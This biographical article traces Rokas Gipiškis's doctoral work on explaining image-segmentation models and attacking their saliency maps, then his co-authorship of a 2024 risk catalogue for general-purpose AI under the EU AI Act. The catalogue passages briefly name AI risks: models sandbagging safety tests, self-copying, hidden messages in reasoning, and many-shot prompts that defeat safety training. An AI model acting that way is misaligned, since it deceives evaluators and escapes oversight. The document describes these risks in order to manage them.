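# Rokas Gipiškis: from explainable AI research to the AI Standards Lab

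## Education, doctoral studies and the two fields behind them

Rokas Gipiškis is a Lithuanian computer scientist whose published work falls into two fields: explainable AI for images, and risk management and technical standards for large AI models. Gipiškis studied philosophy and then computer science. As a doctoral student at Vilnius University from 2020 to 2024, Gipiškis looked for ways to explain the outputs of image-segmentation models, which assign a class label to every pixel of a picture. In October 2024, some months before the dissertation defence, Gipiškis and five co-authors published a catalogue of risk sources in general-purpose AI and measures to manage them. Since then, Gipiškis has worked on standards and risk at the AI Standards Lab, a group that prepares material for people who write AI standards.

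### Degrees and the doctorate

According to the curriculum vitae in the doctoral dissertation *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (Gipiškis, 2025), Gipiškis completed a bachelor's degree at Vytautas Magnus University in 2018, majoring in philosophy and minoring in computer science. Gipiškis then completed a master's in computer science at Vilnius University in 2020 and was a doctoral student there from 2020 to 2024. Olga Kurasova, a professor of informatics at Vilnius, supervised both the master's thesis and the dissertation.

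In the master's thesis *Konvoliuciniai neuroniniai tinklai smegenų navikų segmentavimui magnetinio rezonanso tomografo nuotraukose* ("Convolutional neural networks for brain tumour segmentation in magnetic resonance images"), Gipiškis (2020) tested how accurately three convolutional networks could outline low-grade gliomas. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across an image. Low-grade gliomas are brain tumours that are hard to segment because they are small and stand out poorly from the tissue around them. Adding recurrent residual blocks to one of the networks, SegNet, improved its results.

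The doctorate began as a continuation of this. A Vilnius University staff page from the doctoral years lists Gipiškis in the Cognitive Computing Group, with a study period from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2024 and the theme "Convolutional Neural Networks for the Segmentation of Human Brain Images". Gipiškis presented progress every six months, and the Lithuanian slides show how far the project moved away from that theme.

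In the spring of 2021, Gipiškis's only aim was a network-based method for segmenting brain tumours. In *Konvoliuciniai neuroniniai tinklai galvos smegenų vaizdams segmentuoti* ("Convolutional neural networks for segmenting brain images"), Gipiškis (2021) compared eight published systems by their Dice coefficient, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the region a model marks overlaps with the correct one. The eight scored between 0.82 and 0.91 on whole tumours. Explainability appeared only on the last slide, as one of two topics for the next half-year.

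Gipiškis's slides from autumn 2021, six months later, kept the same title but added interpretability to the aim, which was now to solve the problem of tumour segmentation "and segmentation interpretability". One slide is headed "The evaluation metric is not everything". Gipiškis planned to pair a segmentation network with an explanation method that would make its results easier to understand without lowering the Dice score too much, and already guessed that it would be a post-hoc method, applied after training.

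Gipiškis's experiments then went beyond the official topic. The spring 2022 slides deal mostly with how to measure the quality of an explanation, though Gipiškis still planned to train models on several kinds of brain scan. By the autumn, Gipiškis had developed a first method, which adapted the occlusion technique to segmentation. Occlusion covers part of an image and records how the output changes. The slides reporting this work also list a summer school on human-aligned AI. In spring 2023 the stated object of research was still brain tumours, but Gipiškis reported experiments with three families of explanation method and two papers written during a stay in Naples, one on attacks against segmentation in cyber-physical systems and the other on industrial uses.

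In the autumn of 2023, Gipiškis dropped tumours from the object of study, broadening it to methods of interpretable semantic segmentation for convolutional networks in general. The slides for that half-year kept the brain-imaging title, which changed to *Post-hoc paaiškinamas vaizdų segmentavimas* ("Post-hoc explainable image segmentation") in the autumn 2024 slides. Gipiškis also replaced one of the three research tasks in 2024, planning to study attacks that target the explanations instead of comparing the proposed methods with the best existing ones. The interest in security that runs through the finished dissertation therefore entered the formal plan late, although the Naples paper on attacks had already appeared in *IEEE Systems Journal* in 2023.

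Gipiškis did much of this work abroad. The fullest list of research stays is in Gipiškis's spring 2024 slides:

| Host | Length | Group or department |
|---|---|---|
| University of Milan | 3 months | Industrial, Environmental and Biometric Informatics Laboratory |
| University of Naples | 5 months | M.O.D.A.L. research group, mathematics |
| University of Padua | 4 months | DEI research group, information engineering |
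| National Sun Yat-sen University, Taiwan | 5 months | Artificial intelligence research group |
| National Taiwan University | 2 months, and continuing at the time | Computer science and information engineering |

In total, Gipiškis spent a year in Italy and at least seven months in Taiwan during his four years of study. The stays influenced whom he published with. Francesco Piccialli and Diletta Chiaro co-wrote both papers he submitted from Naples, and Chun-Wei Tsai, who works in Taiwan, co-wrote the 2024 survey of explainable segmentation with him and Kurasova.

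Vilnius University's *Defence of Dissertation* (2025) announced the public defence for noon on 26 June 2025 at the Institute of Data Science and Digital Technologies in Vilnius. Algirdas Lančinskas chaired the five-member panel, drawn from two Vilnius universities and Gdańsk University of Technology in Poland. The university lists the dissertation as defended on that date.

### Explaining a model that labels every pixel

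Deep neural networks can have millions of parameters, and a good test score shows little about how a network arrives at its outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to show why a model gave a particular output or how it works inside. Some researchers use "interpretable" only for models that a person can follow directly, such as a shallow decision tree, and "explainable" for models that need a separate tool to explain their results. Gipiškis treats the two words as synonyms, because most papers on segmentation do, and writes "inherently interpretable" when discussing the design of the model itself.

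A post-hoc explanation comes from such a separate tool, which probes the trained model without changing it and produces an account of its output. For images, this account is usually a saliency map, a picture that marks which parts of the input most affected the result. There are two common ways to make one. An occlusion method slides a grey patch across the image, runs the model again at each position and records how far the score for the chosen class falls. If covering a dog's head makes the score for "dog" collapse, the head was important to the result. A gradient method uses g(x), the raw score that the model gives to the chosen class on image x before it turns its scores into probabilities. The saliency map is the gradient ∂g(x)/∂x, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each pixel's value would move the score.

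Both methods need a single score to explain. An image classifier provides one because it outputs a single label, or a list of probabilities, for the whole picture. A semantic segmentation model instead assigns a class such as "tumour" or "road" to every pixel, so its output is an image of the same size as the input. As Gipiškis explained in the master's thesis, a segmentation network therefore needs a second half, the decoder, which rebuilds the full-size picture from the compressed features extracted by the first half. This nearly doubles the number of parameters compared with a classifier.

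One could treat each pixel as its own small classification and explain it with the usual tools. This works, but it yields one map per pixel, and nobody can read thousands of maps to understand one class in one image. The common remedy is to add up the raw scores for the class over a set A of pixels, for example all those that the model labelled "car":

g(x, A) = Σ g(x, p), summed over the pixels p in A.

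The sum is a single number, so a gradient or occlusion method can work on it as before and return one map for the whole region. But the map merges the reasons behind many separate decisions, and the model may label a pixel at the edge of a tumour using quite different evidence than it uses for a pixel at the centre.

Nobody knows what a correct explanation of a segmentation looks like, and adding up scores doesn't solve this more basic problem either. XAI in general lacks such reference answers, but for classification, researchers can at least propose plausible explanations and ask people to judge them. Gipiškis points out that for segmentation, even the plausible candidates are unclear. It is not obvious whether the map should highlight the whole object or only its boundary, whether the most important pixels can lie outside the object, or what the map should show when the model draws the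 right outline but assigns the wrong class. In medicine, even the correct outline can be uncertain, because experts who outline the same structure by hand often disagree.

Gipiškis uses a case from the earlier literature to show that such maps can still be informative. A U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, recognised sky largely from the trees next to it. The labels were correct and the accuracy score would not have revealed the problem, but a model like this could fail on images of sky over open water or desert. Gipiškis considers explanations most useful when the segmentation is wrong.

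The dissertation reviews serious objections to saliency maps. Some methods work much like edge detectors, producing nearly the same picture whatever the model or its training data, even though the map is supposed to explain that particular model. Several popular attribution methods did little better than random guessing when researchers used them to predict how a model would behave on altered inputs. In one test with human subjects, they helped no more than showing the most similar training image. People may also prefer an appealing explanation to a true one. All this evidence comes from classification, but Gipiškis accepts that it could also apply to segmentation. He replies that better alternatives do not yet exist and that the criticisms can serve as checks on new methods. That is a fair reason to keep studying the maps, but hardly enough for a radiologist to rely on one.

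### Standards and the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act

The other field developed around the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and sets rules for AI systems in high-risk uses and for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. GPAI models, such as large language models, can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of the most capable GPAI models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

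The Act is short on engineering detail, and deliberately so. Legislators fixed the outcomes that providers must achieve and left the methods to technical standards, documents in which experts agree on terms, procedures, tests or limits for a given kind of product. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, a guide that its authors last updated in July 2025, illustrate the gap with Article 9. It requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". Acceptable to whom? Who makes the judgement, and with what techniques? A standard could answer these questions, or supply a checklist of hazards that any competent practitioner should know. It probably could not supply a number. Food-safety experts can cap the lead in a product at so many parts per million because they have long experience with that product; AI systems are too varied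 and too new for this, so their standards will lean on procedure and expert judgement. (Koen Holtman, who works at the AI Standards Lab, is also one of Gipiškis's co-authors on the risk catalogue.)

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requests, the European standards bodies write, and the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, regulators and courts presume that a company following the standard has met the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Companies can ignore the standard and interpret the law for themselves, but they then do not get this presumption.

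JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. It first met in June 2021, two years before the Commission adopted its formal request. Experts appointed through national standards bodies draft the texts in working groups, under confidentiality rules and without pay from CEN or CENELEC. They must reach consensus before a draft goes to the national bodies for comment. The experts then revise it, the national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission assesses the text only after publication, then decides whether to cite it. Hostile comments can force a rewrite. A working group may also drop a disputed topic to get the rest approved, which leaves a gap in the standard.

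The process is slow. The committee missed its deadline of 30 April 2025, and press reports the following month said most of the standards were expected after August 2026. Critics also object to its closed meetings and to the influence of large technology companies, which can afford to send people. Pouget and colleagues report that other participants think the system works well. It is harder to dispute that unpaid labour is a problem, since it limits who takes part and how fast the work goes.

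A further difficulty for GPAI models was that the Commission's first request covered only high-risk systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses the duties that this request left out. Torchio and Goodger (2025) describe it in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards. The code's transparency and copyright chapters concern all GPAI providers, while its safety and security chapter concerns only those whose models carry systemic risk.

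The Code was developed differently from a standard. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. National standards bodies did not vote on it. Work began in July 2024 and the final text was ready a year later, by which time JTC 21 had been at work for four years. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years.

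Signing is voluntary and creates no duties beyond those in the Act. According to the European Commission, signatories can demonstrate compliance more simply, with enforcement focusing on whether they keep to the Code. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, the date from which the Commission can impose fines. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) stresses that signatories do not get a legal presumption of conformity. A provider can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence that it has met the Act's requirements, but regulators and courts do not have to presume that it has.

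## Doctoral research on explaining image segmentation

### Brain scans and covered patches

The doctoral research began with brain tumour segmentation. In the conference poster *Application of CNNs for Brain MRI Image Segmentation*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2021) tested three networks on scans of 110 patients from five medical centres. Attention U-Net reached a Dice overlap score of 0.877, U-Net 0.870 and SegNet 0.800.

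They also tried Grad-CAM, an explanation method that uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. A feature map is the grid of values that one learned filter produces as it passes over the image. They applied Grad-CAM to networks trained on non-medical images and, as they had expected, the saliency maps had no useful relation to diagnostic criteria. They still proposed it as a way for doctors to check whether a network with a high Dice score uses the right evidence, but they showed no example of this working.

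For a June 2023 conference paper, also with Kurasova, Gipiškis turned to occlusion and to everyday photographs, where judging a map requires no medical training. He slid a square patch across the image as for a classifier, moving it by its own width each time, but measured the effect by the drop in the Dice score for a chosen class.

Gipiškis applied this to two existing networks, FCN and DeepLabV3, using pictures from COCO, a public image collection of common objects. Covering an image took 294 positions with patches of 30×30 pixels and 2,752 with patches of 10×10 pixels, and the network has to run again for each position.

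In most images, the Dice scores differed only in the third decimal place, so the raw map looked almost uniform. Covering part of an object usually removed only that part from the output, and the network could probably fill small gaps from the surroundings. Gipiškis therefore rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, which raised their standard deviation by two to three orders of magnitude. The rescaled map is legible, but it looks equally vivid whether the patches mattered a great deal or hardly at all. Summing the network's raw scores for the class instead of using Dice gave more sensitive maps, and he thinks this may be the better choice.

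The colour of the patch also affected the score. Against a light background, the network sometimes labelled a large black patch as part of the object, so the score reflected the patch itself as well as what it hid.

Gipiškis used deletion curves to compare patches numerically. He took a finished map, covered the pixels it ranked highest, then the next highest, and plotted the model's score for the class as more of the image was covered. A steep fall suggests the map ranked the pixels well. He drew these curves for photographs of an aeroplane and a dog. With 50×50 patches, grey gave steeper falls than black or white, and black usually did worst. Smaller patches tended to do better. With 10×10 black patches, the aeroplane score reached zero once 20 to 30% of the pixels were hidden.

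Gipiškis concludes that patches close in colour to the image work best, but two photographs are weak evidence for this. He also questions deletion curves in general, because a photograph full of blank squares is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall partly for that reason.

### Switching off feature maps

Ablation-CAM changes values inside the network rather than in the image. Desai and Ramaswamy introduced it for classifiers in 2020. Gipiskis, Chiaro and colleagues (2023) adapted it to segmentation, intended for fruit-pitting machines, in *Ablation Studies in Activation Maps for Explainable Semantic Segmentation in Industry 4.0*. Their data came from CTI FoodTech, which makes fruit-processing machinery and whose operators had marked the pit and the suture line (the seam of the fruit) on 752 peach images. The researchers merged the two marks into a single "cutting line"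 class and trained a U-Net, which reached a mean Dice score of 0.778 on the test images.

For a class c, let L_c be the sum of the raw scores for c over all the pixels that the network assigns to c. Now set every value in feature map k to zero, run the network again and call the new sum L_c^k. The weight of that feature map is

w_k = (L_c − L_c^k) / L_c.

Suppose L_c is 1,000 and switching off one feature map lowers it to 800. That map's weight is (1,000 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.2. A feature map whose removal lowers L_c only to 990 gets a weight of 0.01. L_c counts only pixels labelled c, so it can fall because their scores shrink or because some of them move to another class. The method then multiplies each feature map in the layer by its weight, adds the results and enlarges the sum to the size of the image.

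In the peach network, Gipiškis chose a layer near the end of the encoder with 256 feature maps. This layer gave a 24×24 explanation, which had to be enlarged to fit the 192×192 image. He also ran the method on an FCN with COCO images, using a layer with 1,024 feature maps. Dice also worked in place of the summed scores, but the explanations looked worse.

On the peaches, the maps centred on the pit and were much less noisy than gradient maps. The most interesting result came from a peach that the network had segmented badly. Its map highlighted the oval of the pit but nothing along the suture line, where the network had performed poorly. But an engineer could already see the poor outline in the output, so the map confirms the fault more than it explains it.

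Gipiškis also switched off only parts of the feature maps, either on the cutting line or in the background. Switching off the part on the cutting line did more damage, which matches earlier findings for classifiers. The dissertation lists this result among its main conclusions, but the plotted comparison comes from 50 random rounds on one peach image.

### Gradients, noise and cost

A gradient map requires one backward pass through the network from the summed class scores, without using patches or switching anything off. Gipiškis takes the absolute values of the gradients, so the map shows how much each pixel affects the summed score, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

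These maps are quick to compute but noisy. On the peaches, they marked the right area along with a wide band around it. SmoothGrad, an existing remedy, makes many copies of the image with random noise added, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. Gipiškis used 50 copies and found that more would usually not make the result clearer.

| Method | Altered inputs or networks per explanation | Noise in the map |
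|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None; one forward and one backward pass | Considerable |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies, each with both passes | Less than the plain gradient |
| Ablation-CAM | 256 (peach U-Net) or 1,024 (FCN) | Less than the plain gradient |
| Occlusion | 294 (30×30 patches) or 2,752 (10×10 patches) | Varies; a cut-off removes some |

Gipiškis therefore recommends gradient methods when time or hardware is limited, and the slower methods when a clearer map justifies the extra time. The amount of computation follows directly from the number of runs each method needs. The ranking by noise is less certain because he judged it by eye.

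How much computation a method needs also determines whether it could serve purposes other than explanation. In *XAI-driven Model Improvements in Interpretable Image Segmentation* (2024), Gipiškis proposed using saliency maps to improve the models themselves. The dissertation develops two versions of the idea. In one, a small "student" network would have to produce saliency maps like those of a well-trained "teacher", which would help an automated search find compact designs. The other is for networks that store old training images to avoid forgetting earlier tasks. For classifiers, researchers have saved memory by keeping only the important part of each image, but a segmentation network has to label every pixel and may need the context. Gipiškis suggests keeping the important region at full resolution and shrinking the rest. Neither version has been tested in experiments.

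### Explanations that an attacker can choose

An adversarial attack changes an image, ideally too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that misleads a model. In *The Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Semantic Segmentation in Cyber–Physical Systems*, Gipiskis, Chiaro and colleagues (2023) studied how such attacks affect gradient maps. They used the peach images and a public set of 400 aerial drone pictures from Graz University of Technology, with 20 classes such as people, cars and obstacles.

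They first attacked the segmentation and measured how much the saliency map changed along with it. On 25 peach images, most of the maps produced after the attack scored between 0.1 and 0.3 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. This is the closest evidence for the broader claim Gipiškis defends, that explanation methods can help detect attacks. It is weak because the comparison requires the map of the untouched image, which a defender would not normally have.

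In the other experiment, Gipiškis and colleagues attacked the explanation itself. They altered images so that the saliency map resembled one chosen in advance, while the picture and its segmentation stayed nearly the same. In a drone picture, the map for vegetation became close to the map for a person. In a peach picture, the map for the cutting line turned into that of a different peach. Earlier researchers had done this to classifiers, and Gipiškis extended it to segmentation.

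The attack took longer than similar attacks on classifiers, and some attempts left visible distortions near the corners of the image. Gipiškis leaves open whether it would work on a model whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. But because some attempts succeeded, an inspector cannot conclude from a correct segmentation and a sensible saliency map alone that the model relied on sensible evidence.

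### The 2024 survey and the objections to saliency maps

By 2024 there were enough methods for a map of the field. An earlier review had covered only post-hoc methods in medicine. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond*, took in all application areas and all types of method, searching Google Scholar by keyword and then following citations in both directions. They sorted the methods into five groups by how each produces its explanation:

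- Prototype-based methods compare the image, or parts of it, with typical examples from the training data.
- Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the input that would change the output. One system for driving scenes turns a solid road marking into a dashed one.
- Perturbation-based methods disturb the image or the network's feature maps and measure the effect. Occlusion and Ablation-CAM belong here.
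- Gradient-based methods compute how sensitive the output is to pixels or feature maps. The best known for segmentation is Seg-Grad-CAM, an extension of Grad-CAM.
- Architecture-based methods build the explanation into the network before or during training. One brain-tumour model passes short symbolic "sentences" between two of its parts.

The groups overlap. Prototype methods could also count as architecture-based because they usually need an extra layer in the network. Gipiškis keeps them separate mainly because the literature on classifiers does. Most methods in the field are post-hoc and explain one image at a time. Most papers also evaluate their maps by printing them side by side for the reader to judge.

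That habit is risky because some saliency methods behave like edge detectors, producing the tidy outlines a reader hopes to see, and nobody has a reference answer for a correct explanation. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explainable computer vision, includes a simple check for this fault among its measures. If randomising the model leaves the saliency map unchanged, the method is unreliable. In tests on classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed some checks of this kind.

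Other objections are harder to answer with a better algorithm. Gipiškis cites a study that questions whether post-hoc explanations can reveal a spurious correlation the user does not already suspect, arguably the situation in which a hospital would need them most. Another study, on reinforcement learning, criticises saliency maps as subjective and often unfalsifiable, because people interpret them in ways that no later result could contradict.

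He replies, borrowing from critics of a related technique, that the field advances "dialectically". Someone proposes a method, others find where it fails, and the failures lead to a more reliable method. The same critics accept that some explanation tools are useful for exploration. The dialectical account is reasonable, but it depends on people looking for the failures. Gipiškis found no study of the specific limits of explanation methods for segmentation, and no paper devoted solely to evaluating them.

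### Tests of explanations since the survey

*XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) cites the survey on the lack of evaluation work and compares six methods on a dataset of buildings. One test removes the pixels that a method highlights and runs the model again. On intact images, the model found 93.6% of the building pixels. This fell to 49.1% after removing the pixels highlighted by Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by the model's score rather than by gradients. With a version of Ablation-CAM, the model still found 85.6%, almost the same as with Grad-CAM.

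Score-CAM also came first when the model received only the highlighted pixels. However, both tests favour methods that mark more of the image, because the framework thresholds all maps at the same intensity rather than the same area. The results still give reason for caution about Ablation-CAM, whose maps looked cleaner than those from plain gradients on Gipiškis's peaches but covered broad regions with little precision on the buildings.

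Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, report that researchers still almost always judge segmentation maps by how plausible they look. They tested four methods on three networks and two public datasets. For each map, they covered the top-ranked fifth of the pixels inside the target region and measured how far the model's confidence in that region fell. They did the same outside the region to catch maps that give credit to irrelevant pixels.

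An occlusion method did best on both counts. A gradient method was fastest, and its maps changed least when the researchers slightly altered the image. A hybrid of the two beat the purely gradient-based methods on the main test in every completed run, but took much longer. Occlusion has a built-in advantage on this test because it ranks pixels by covering them, and the test scores that ranking by covering them again.

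The speed result agrees with the dissertation, but the stability result conflicts with it, since Gipiškis considers instability a weakness of gradients. The stability findings may differ because he worked with raw pixel gradients, while Sakib and colleagues combined gradients with the values of a feature layer inside the network.

Engineers are applying the same techniques to new problems. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) adapts Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM to find the tips of cracks, and measures the effect of each change using either aggregated raw scores or Dice, the two options Gipiškis had tried on peaches. Other researchers look for explanations in the model's design. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) does this for models that learn a new class from as few as one example.

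### Links to AI safety and regulation

Gipiškis gives three reasons why explainable AI has grown quickly since 2012. Industry needs models it can trust, researchers in machine-learning safety worry about where AI development is heading, and there is a "bureaucratic and top-down political emphasis on AI regulation". He cites the 2024 risk catalogue for the last reason.

He finds little research on whether explanation methods for segmentation withstand attack, and his adversarial experiments add to it. He wants researchers to test each explanation method for weaknesses, as they would test the model it explains, because the organisations that deploy these methods and the people who use them need to know whether they are secure. He also suggests that when the most important pixels in an explanation map lie outside the object, this may point to bias or tampering. For future work he recommends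 mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a network computes its output.

Gipiškis expects better post-hoc explanations to make regulatory compliance easier, especially in medicine and sensitive industries. He notes that the EU AI Act and a US executive order emphasize transparency, but he does not tie any of his methods to a particular legal duty. His own attack results complicate this, because a regulator would need some way to tell that nobody had manipulated the saliency maps before accepting them as evidence.

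## The move to the AI Standards Lab and the 2024 risk catalogue

### From the doctorate to the lab

In August 2022, near the end of his second doctoral year, Gipiškis attended the four-day Human-aligned AI Summer School in Czechia. His academic documents show no earlier sign of contact with AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In his progress slides that autumn, he listed the event without comment beside a deep-learning school held in Spain the year before. He planned to continue working on saliency maps over the next six months.

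The first document linking Gipiškis to the AI Standards Lab appeared more than two years later, in October 2024, just after his official study period ended. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. Gipiškis gave both the lab and Vilnius University as affiliations, but all six authors did the research at the lab. Chun-Wei Tsai, his co-author on the survey of explainable segmentation, commented on an early draft. Gipiškis does not mention in the slides or the catalogue when, how or why he joined the lab.

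The lab began in March 2023 as a pilot project at AI Safety Camp, an online programme that forms teams of newcomers to try out safety research. Koen Holtman led a team of seven. According to AI Safety Camp (2023), they rewrote findings from the research literature as draft text for JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act. Holtman and some of the outside collaborators were active members of the committee and could propose the text there. The team wanted each contribution to stay within the scope of the Act and reduce long-term threats to humanity's survival.

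According to the Center for Data Innovation's short biography *Koen Holtman*, Holtman has a doctorate in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology and previously worked as a systems architect in industrial research. In the profile *AI Governance Researcher, European Parliament*, a member of the camp team describes Holtman as the Dutch representative on JTC 21. Two others from that team, Ariel Gil and Ze Shen Chin, later co-wrote the catalogue. The camp's 2023 list of members does not include the remaining authors, Gipiškis, Ayrton San Joaquin and Adrian Regenfuß. The catalogue lists Gipiškis and San Joaquin first, as equal contributors, and the other four authors in random order.

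After the pilot, the AI Standards Lab sought two or three full-time research analysts for eight to twelve months at 25 to 35 dollars an hour, with applications due by 21 January 2024. The analysts would follow an internal style guide to turn current safety research into "risk checklists" for JTC 21, listing risk sources, harms and measures. Ready-made text could save a good deal of work for JTC 21's experts, whom the standards bodies do not pay. *Research Volunteers*, an undated notice apparently from the same lab, invited people to review drafts for two to five hours a week before writing their own. None of these documents connects Gipiškis with either role.

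The lab was still looking for money when it advertised the analyst posts. It later received $200,000 for work on standards and risk management frameworks from Open Philanthropy, which has advanced AI as one of its main funding areas. The funder's announcement, *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*, is undated. In a list of Open Philanthropy grants, the award appears near several titled "May 2024", which suggests a date around then.

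### What the catalogue contains

The catalogue has well over a hundred entries, each describing either a risk source or a risk management measure in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote it for people who draft standards and codes of practice, and for the engineers and regulators who work with them. They use four basic terms:

- **Risk** is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is the AI Act's definition.
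- **Harm** is a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment.
- **A risk source** is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination.
- **A risk management measure** is a measure designed to lower risk, alone or with others.

For example, if an AI assistant can open any network connection, that unrestricted access is a risk source. The harm might be a leak of confidential data, and the risk depends on how likely the leak is and how much damage it would do. A whitelist, which allows only the connections the assistant needs, is a risk management measure.

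The last two terms are broad. Identifying a problem counts as a measure, so a test qualifies even if it fixes nothing. Risk sources include what people do or fail to do, and the ways a measure can fall short.

The entries run from the collection of training data to the effects of AI on society. The authors sorted them into seven parts, illustrated here with one source and one measure from each:

| Part | A risk source | A measure |
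|---|---|---|
| Model development | Someone poisons the data used to fine-tune a model | Data cleaning |
| Evaluations | Test questions leak into the training data | Unique marker strings that make leaked test files easy to find |
| Attacks and failure modes | A long prompt full of harmful examples overcomes safety training | None; this part lists only sources |
| Agency | A system copies itself to other computers | Tests of whether it can do so (experimental) |
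| Deployment | A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights | Staged release of the weights |
| Cybersecurity | A system sends data out unintentionally | Access limited to what the task needs |
| Impacts | An AI component fails in critical infrastructure | A backup that does not depend on general-purpose AI |

Other projects had already collected AI risks. The most similar, the AI Risk Repository, classifies them by cause and by domain. MITRE ATLAS lists attacks and mitigations but covers only security. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues differs from the repository mainly because it also includes measures for managing risks and because drafters can paste its entries straight into a standard.

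### From adversarial examples to robustness certificates

The entries on adversarial examples show how a risk management measure can create a new risk source. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to mislead a model, like those Gipiškis used against segmentation models. A sticker on a stop sign, for instance, might make a car's vision system treat the sign as an instruction to accelerate.

One measure is adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs and train the model to give the correct output for them. But this can lead to robust overfitting, where further training after a certain point makes the model less resistant to attacks on images outside the training set. The catalogue lists robust overfitting as a separate risk source.

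A robustness certificate goes further by proving that certain changes to an input cannot alter the result. For a model f and an image x, a certificate of this kind guarantees that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Here ‖δ‖ is the total size of the changes to the pixels, usually measured as Euclidean distance, and r is the radius within which the guarantee holds. A sticker on a real sign may well change the pixels by more than r. The certificate can also help an attacker by showing where the guarantee ends, so that the attacker can search just beyond that point. The catalogue lists this as another risk source.

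The catalogue does not formally link each source to the measures that address it. A careful reader will connect these entries because they are close together, but a drafter who copied only the ones on adversarial training and robustness certificates would leave out both warnings.

### The "experimental" label

The catalogue labels robustness certificates "experimental", a term it uses for measures that often show some effect in the literature but whose drawbacks researchers do not yet understand well. The label could matter legally because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the state of the art. The European Commission defines this as accepted good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage.

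Risk sources carry no such label. Gipiškis and colleagues believe that safety engineers should treat knowledge of all of them as part of the state of the art. This is a strong claim for some entries, such as the one on models that deliberately underperform in safety tests so that developers will classify them as safe. Gipiškis and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent, but acknowledge that it did not involve AI. It is sensible to warn engineers about a danger before anyone has seen much of it, but that does not make it established knowledge.

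They also apply the label unevenly. Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning to remove hidden messages doesn't carry it, though only one cited paper supports the measure. Neither does a dashboard that would show users what strategies a model is pursuing. Few engineers in 2024 would have called either one accepted practice, and a drafter who took the missing label to mean that they were could easily give them too much weight.

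### Where the entries fit in safety engineering

Safety engineers look for what could go wrong, evaluate the risks, choose measures and decide whether the product is safe enough to release. If it isn't, they change the product or the measures and repeat the process, which continues after release. The authors designed the risk sources as a checklist for the first step, where the main danger is overlooking something. The measures support several other steps, including monitoring.

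The authors consider judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable to be the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because the judgement is partly technical and partly moral and no approved standard provides a threshold. They argue that, under the AI Act, a provider should investigate what society finds acceptable rather than leave the moral part to its engineers or managers alone. The catalogue does not cover how to do this or define what "acceptable" means in the Act.

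Gipiškis and colleagues released the whole catalogue and their account of the engineering process into the public domain to make copying easy. They wrote the entries in their own words to keep out other people's copyrighted text. Anyone may copy or change the text without giving credit. This suits a committee that needs wording it can revise freely, but it makes the catalogue's influence hard to trace, because a standard could contain whole paragraphs of it without naming the source.

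The Commission's first request to JTC 21 left out general-purpose models, the catalogue's main subject. But drafting of the Code of Practice had begun by October 2024, so the catalogue could be used there too. Gipiškis and his co-authors say they wrote it for codes as well as standards.

### Interpretability and explainability

One part of the catalogue, with six risk sources and six measures, covers Gipiškis's doctoral subject. These entries are joint work, and the catalogue does not identify who wrote each one.

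Several entries in the catalogue repeat concerns from Gipiškis's dissertation. One is that people may trust an explanation because it agrees with what they already believed. Some saliency methods, for example, highlight the edges of objects whatever the model has learned. The catalogue includes a sensitivity test for this problem, in which an engineer makes a saliency map, scrambles the model's parameters and makes another. If the two maps look alike, the method was not responding to the model and is unreliable. Another version of the test changes the data instead. Gipiškis proposes in the dissertation to use such criticisms as checks on new methods, and the catalogue turns this idea into a test that a standard could require. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

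According to the catalogue, an attacker can use imperceptible noise to manipulate a model's explanation "arbitrarily" while leaving its output unchanged. It cites research on image classifiers. Gipiškis's own segmentation experiments from the year before were less clear-cut, since some attempts left visible distortions. The cited work may justify the wording for classifiers, but a standards writer should not assume that the claim holds for every kind of image model.

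The catalogue's interpretability section has no measure against these attacks. The sensitivity test would not be an adequate one, because plain gradient maps, the type Gipiškis manipulated, passed some versions of it on classifiers.

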